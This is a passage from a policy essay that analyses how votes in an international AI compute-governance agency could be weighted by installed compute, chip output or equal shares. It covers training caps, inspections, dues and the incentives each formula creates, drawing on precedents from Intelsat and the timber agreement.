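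Countries with little compute can also join a different organization. The conference in Shanghai marked the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, although most have limited technology. China, Russia, Brazil and Malaysia belong to it, but the United States doesn't. WAICO's priorities are training, technology sharing and support for the UN, so it isn't a substitute for a regulator, but it gives its members less reason to accept a minor role in an agency that others control.

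Giving states without chips their own class of 1,000 votes is better than equal votes. As a class, these states could then reject a weak training cap, but they couldn't impose a strict one. If the two classes disagreed, there would be no cap, which would suit any government that wanted no limits.

Forethought's 10 per cent for outsiders would give them even less influence. If 150 countries shared the half that is divided equally, each would get 0.03 per cent from it, but a seat on the project's board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment.

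### How do these arguments apply to actual decisions?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a cap on the computation used in a training run. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic), so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The choice of cap determines which countries are able to break the rule.

One H100 running at half its top speed would take about 23,000 days to do 10²⁴ operations, the lowest cap. A thousand H100s could reach that cap in a little over three weeks, and at the end of 2025 that many chips would have given a country a twentieth of a vote. Reaching the highest cap in the same time would take a million H100s, which would have given a country about 50 votes.

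A low cap would restrict many countries that would have almost no say if votes were weighted by installed compute. The case for favouring holders is much stronger with a high cap, because only a few countries could break it. Chip makers could help enforce either cap, but they also have a reason to resist strict limits, which might reduce demand for their chips. People in other countries have their best claim to a say when the cap is set, since they would share the consequences of a bad decision.

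Holders have the strongest case for extra votes on inspection rules, because inspectors would mostly visit their data centres and might see commercial secrets there. Makers have the same case on factory rules. A treaty could weight votes on data centre rules by installed compute and votes on factory rules by chip output. Members would then argue about which kind of rule they were voting on. A registry of serial numbers, for example, starts in a factory but is useful only if data centres keep it up to date.

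Neither argument justifies letting a state vote on whether inspectors may visit one of its own sites. Under Article III of MIRI's draft, the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to check a suspected violation, and must act by consensus. Read on its own, that article would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. It would be safer for members to vote on the general rules and leave decisions about individual inspections to the agency's staff.

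Suppose the class with chips owes $200 million a year towards the agency's budget, and each member's votes determine its contribution, as in the timber agreement. If votes are based on installed compute, the United States pays about $144 million and Taiwan about $4 million. If they are based on chip output, the United States pays $10 million and Taiwan $182 million.

The first division is easier to defend, because Taiwan's economy is much smaller and much of the profit on the chips it makes goes to Nvidia in California. But an agency that gets 72 per cent of this money from one government would struggle to survive if that government left. AEI points out that UN bodies already depend heavily on American funding, and that Washington has been reassessing its membership of international organisations.

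### What would each measure encourage?

A timber producer keeps most of its forest votes by leaving its forest standing. To keep its compute votes, a country would have to expand its installed compute as fast as the rest of the world, because votes depend on shares and the world total has been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, a small holder that bought nothing for a year would lose about 60 per cent of its votes even if all its chips kept running.

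Critics of the timber formula complain that its export votes reward logging, but its forest votes reward keeping forest. With compute, votes for holdings and votes for trade would both reward growth, which is an awkward incentive for an agency that might exist to slow AI development.

| What a government might do | If votes follow installed compute | If votes follow chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more chips than it needs | It gains votes | The country that makes them gains votes |
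| Keep obsolete chips in service | It keeps their votes | No effect |
| Persuade companies to build data centres in an ally's territory | The ally gains votes | No effect |
| Withhold chips from other countries | The buyers' votes shrink over time | It loses nothing if its factories keep running |
| Subsidise a chip factory | It gains only if the chips stay at home | It gains votes |

Obsolete chips are the smallest of these problems at present. Only about 6 per cent of the world's compute is more than two years old, so older chips would account for about 60 votes, most of which would go to the United States anyway. If growth slowed, old chips would make up more of the total and governments would have more reason to keep them.

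The cost of holding a vote depends on how the treaty defines "in service". An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run. If it could earn only $0.30, keeping enough A100s running to hold one vote would cost about $55 million a year. If chips still counted as "in service" when switched off, holding that vote would cost little more than the floor space to store them.

Moving data centres could have a larger effect, especially if the treaty caps votes. From 1973 Intelsat limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. If votes were based on installed compute and capped at 400, the United States would have far more compute than it needed to reach the cap, so it could give some up without losing a vote.

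If American companies put data centres with 5 per cent of the world's compute in Britain instead of at home, the United States would still have 400 votes. Britain would go from about 40 to 125, and China would fall from 214 to 182. The companies would have built the data centres anyway, so the American government could give an ally many more votes at little extra cost.

If location determines votes, member governments have some reason to keep data centres at home or in another member country. This incentive is useful because companies might otherwise move them to countries outside the agency to avoid inspections.

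Withholding exports is more troubling, because when votes follow installed compute, anyone who can block chip sales can also reduce a rival's votes. On the middle estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If the United States had stopped all the smuggling and buyers elsewhere had taken the chips, China would have about 67 votes instead of 100. An American official might welcome that result, but it would give China a reason not to join such an agency.

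Under a chip output measure, an embargo wouldn't reduce the buyer's votes, but the maker wouldn't lose any either, as long as its factories kept producing. The timber formula does better on this point because it counts exports, so a country that stopped exporting would eventually lose its export votes.

The main argument for favouring states that make chips is that there are few of them, but votes for chip output would give every large government a reason to subsidise its own factories. The more governments succeeded, the harder it would be to monitor production or cut off a country that broke the rules. MIRI's draft lists looser supply-chain bottlenecks among the changes that could make robust monitoring impossible.

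### Is a vote worth enough to change behaviour?

At the end of 2025, one vote in 1,000 represented about 20,000 H100-equivalents. A small holder would have to spend roughly $300 million on chips to gain one vote if each H100-equivalent cost about $14,600, the earlier figure for Nvidia's B200. The cost would be more than $600 million at the price in the MIRI draft, which puts 16 H100s at about $500,000. Buildings and electricity would add to that.

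Large holders would pay more for each extra vote, because their purchases also increase the total used to calculate everyone's share. The United States, with 72 per cent of the compute, would need about 72,000 more H100-equivalents to gain one vote, at a cost of just over $1 billion.

The vote would also shrink as the world total grew. If the total grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year, the chips that had earned a full vote would earn less than 0.4 of one. No sensible government would build a data centre just to gain votes. Companies are on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year because they expect to make money or fear falling behind, and votes would hardly affect that spending.

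Under the timber pattern, where 300 votes depend on installed compute, Taiwan was 15 votes short of the threshold for blocking important decisions alone. It could close the gap by raising its share of the world's installed compute from about 2 to 7 per cent. At the end of 2025, that would have taken about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $16 billion. A government might well pay that for a veto over the rules for its most important industry, especially since it could also use the chips.

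Under the same formula, the United States was 63 votes short of a veto. It couldn't realistically close that gap by buying chips, because it would need 93 per cent of the world's installed compute, but it could by raising its share of chip output from 5 to 26 per cent at Taiwan's expense. Washington already has security reasons to want more chip factories at home, so the prospect of a veto might strengthen the case for a subsidy but probably wouldn't decide it.

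Changing a definition is easier than any of this. Intelsat counted domestic telephone calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Forethought, this inflated the American share without any extra calls being made, because the United States had places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to call. An AI treaty that rated chips by their fastest arithmetic could similarly double a B200's weight relative to an H100's, which would benefit countries with newer chips. Governments are more likely to fight over clauses like that than to buy chips for votes, just as several oil exporters found it easier to revise their reserve figures than to discover more oil.

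### Could the treaty remove the bad incentives?

One remedy is to base votes permanently on a past year, such as 2025. A government could not then change its votes by buying chips, keeping old ones, blocking exports or subsidising factories. Negotiators would have to choose a year that had already passed, because announcing a future date would encourage a rush to build before then.

With a fixed reference year, however, the votes soon stop reflecting the industry. In the earlier two-country example, the veteran had 647 votes when it stopped buying chips. It would still have 647 three years later, when it held only about 6 per cent of the two countries' compute. Countries that expected to catch up would object, and the leaders would have little reason to agree to a change.

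Intelsat dealt with this by making its first agreement temporary. The United States quickly got a favourable share of the votes in return for promising to renegotiate. New rules took effect in 1973, about nine years after the first agreement. That would be far too long for AI, because at the present rate compute would grow more than 5,000-fold in nine years. Even if growth slowed sharply, a reference year would need to expire after two or three years. Governments would then start to anticipate the next reference year and regain some of the incentive to build.

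Higher dues for countries with more votes would discourage them from exaggerating, but the dues would have to be much larger than in most international organisations. If the class with chips owed $200 million a year, each vote would cost $200,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the price of the chips behind it. The agency would have to collect about $3 billion a year from the class to charge even 1 per cent of that price.

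With dues that high, a country could save money by hiding chips. That wouldn't matter much if the chip count were used only to set votes. But if the agency also had to enforce a training cap, hiding chips would be worse than exaggerating their number, because hidden chips can still be used for training. The agency would also depend even more on its largest contributor.

Counting only declared and inspected compute avoids that trap, because a country that hid chips would lose votes. However, the count would not measure a country's real computing power, because military data centres and smuggled chips would mostly be left out. China could gain about 33 votes by declaring its smuggled chips, but it would probably keep them secret, because their serial numbers might lead American investigators to the dealers who supplied them.

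MIRI's draft argues that voluntary declarations can't provide enough assurance for a ban on superintelligence, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. A government that hid a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would forfeit only about 5 votes, which is a weak penalty if it wants to break the rules. The agency would therefore still need to search for hidden chips. Inspection also wouldn't reduce the reward for building data centres, since a new one earns votes as soon as its owner declares it.

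A mixed formula makes it harder for a country to buy itself more votes. If only 300 of the 1,000 votes depend on installed compute, each of those votes costs a small holder about $1 billion in chips instead of $300 million. A country also can't increase its equal votes by building anything. But negotiators would have to define and verify two quantities, and a government could seek votes by increasing whichever was easier.

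Mixing the measures can also make buying chips more worthwhile, because it brings more countries close to a threshold. Under the timber pattern, Taiwan could gain a veto by buying $16 billion of chips, but if votes followed installed compute alone, the same purchase would leave it with only about 70 votes.
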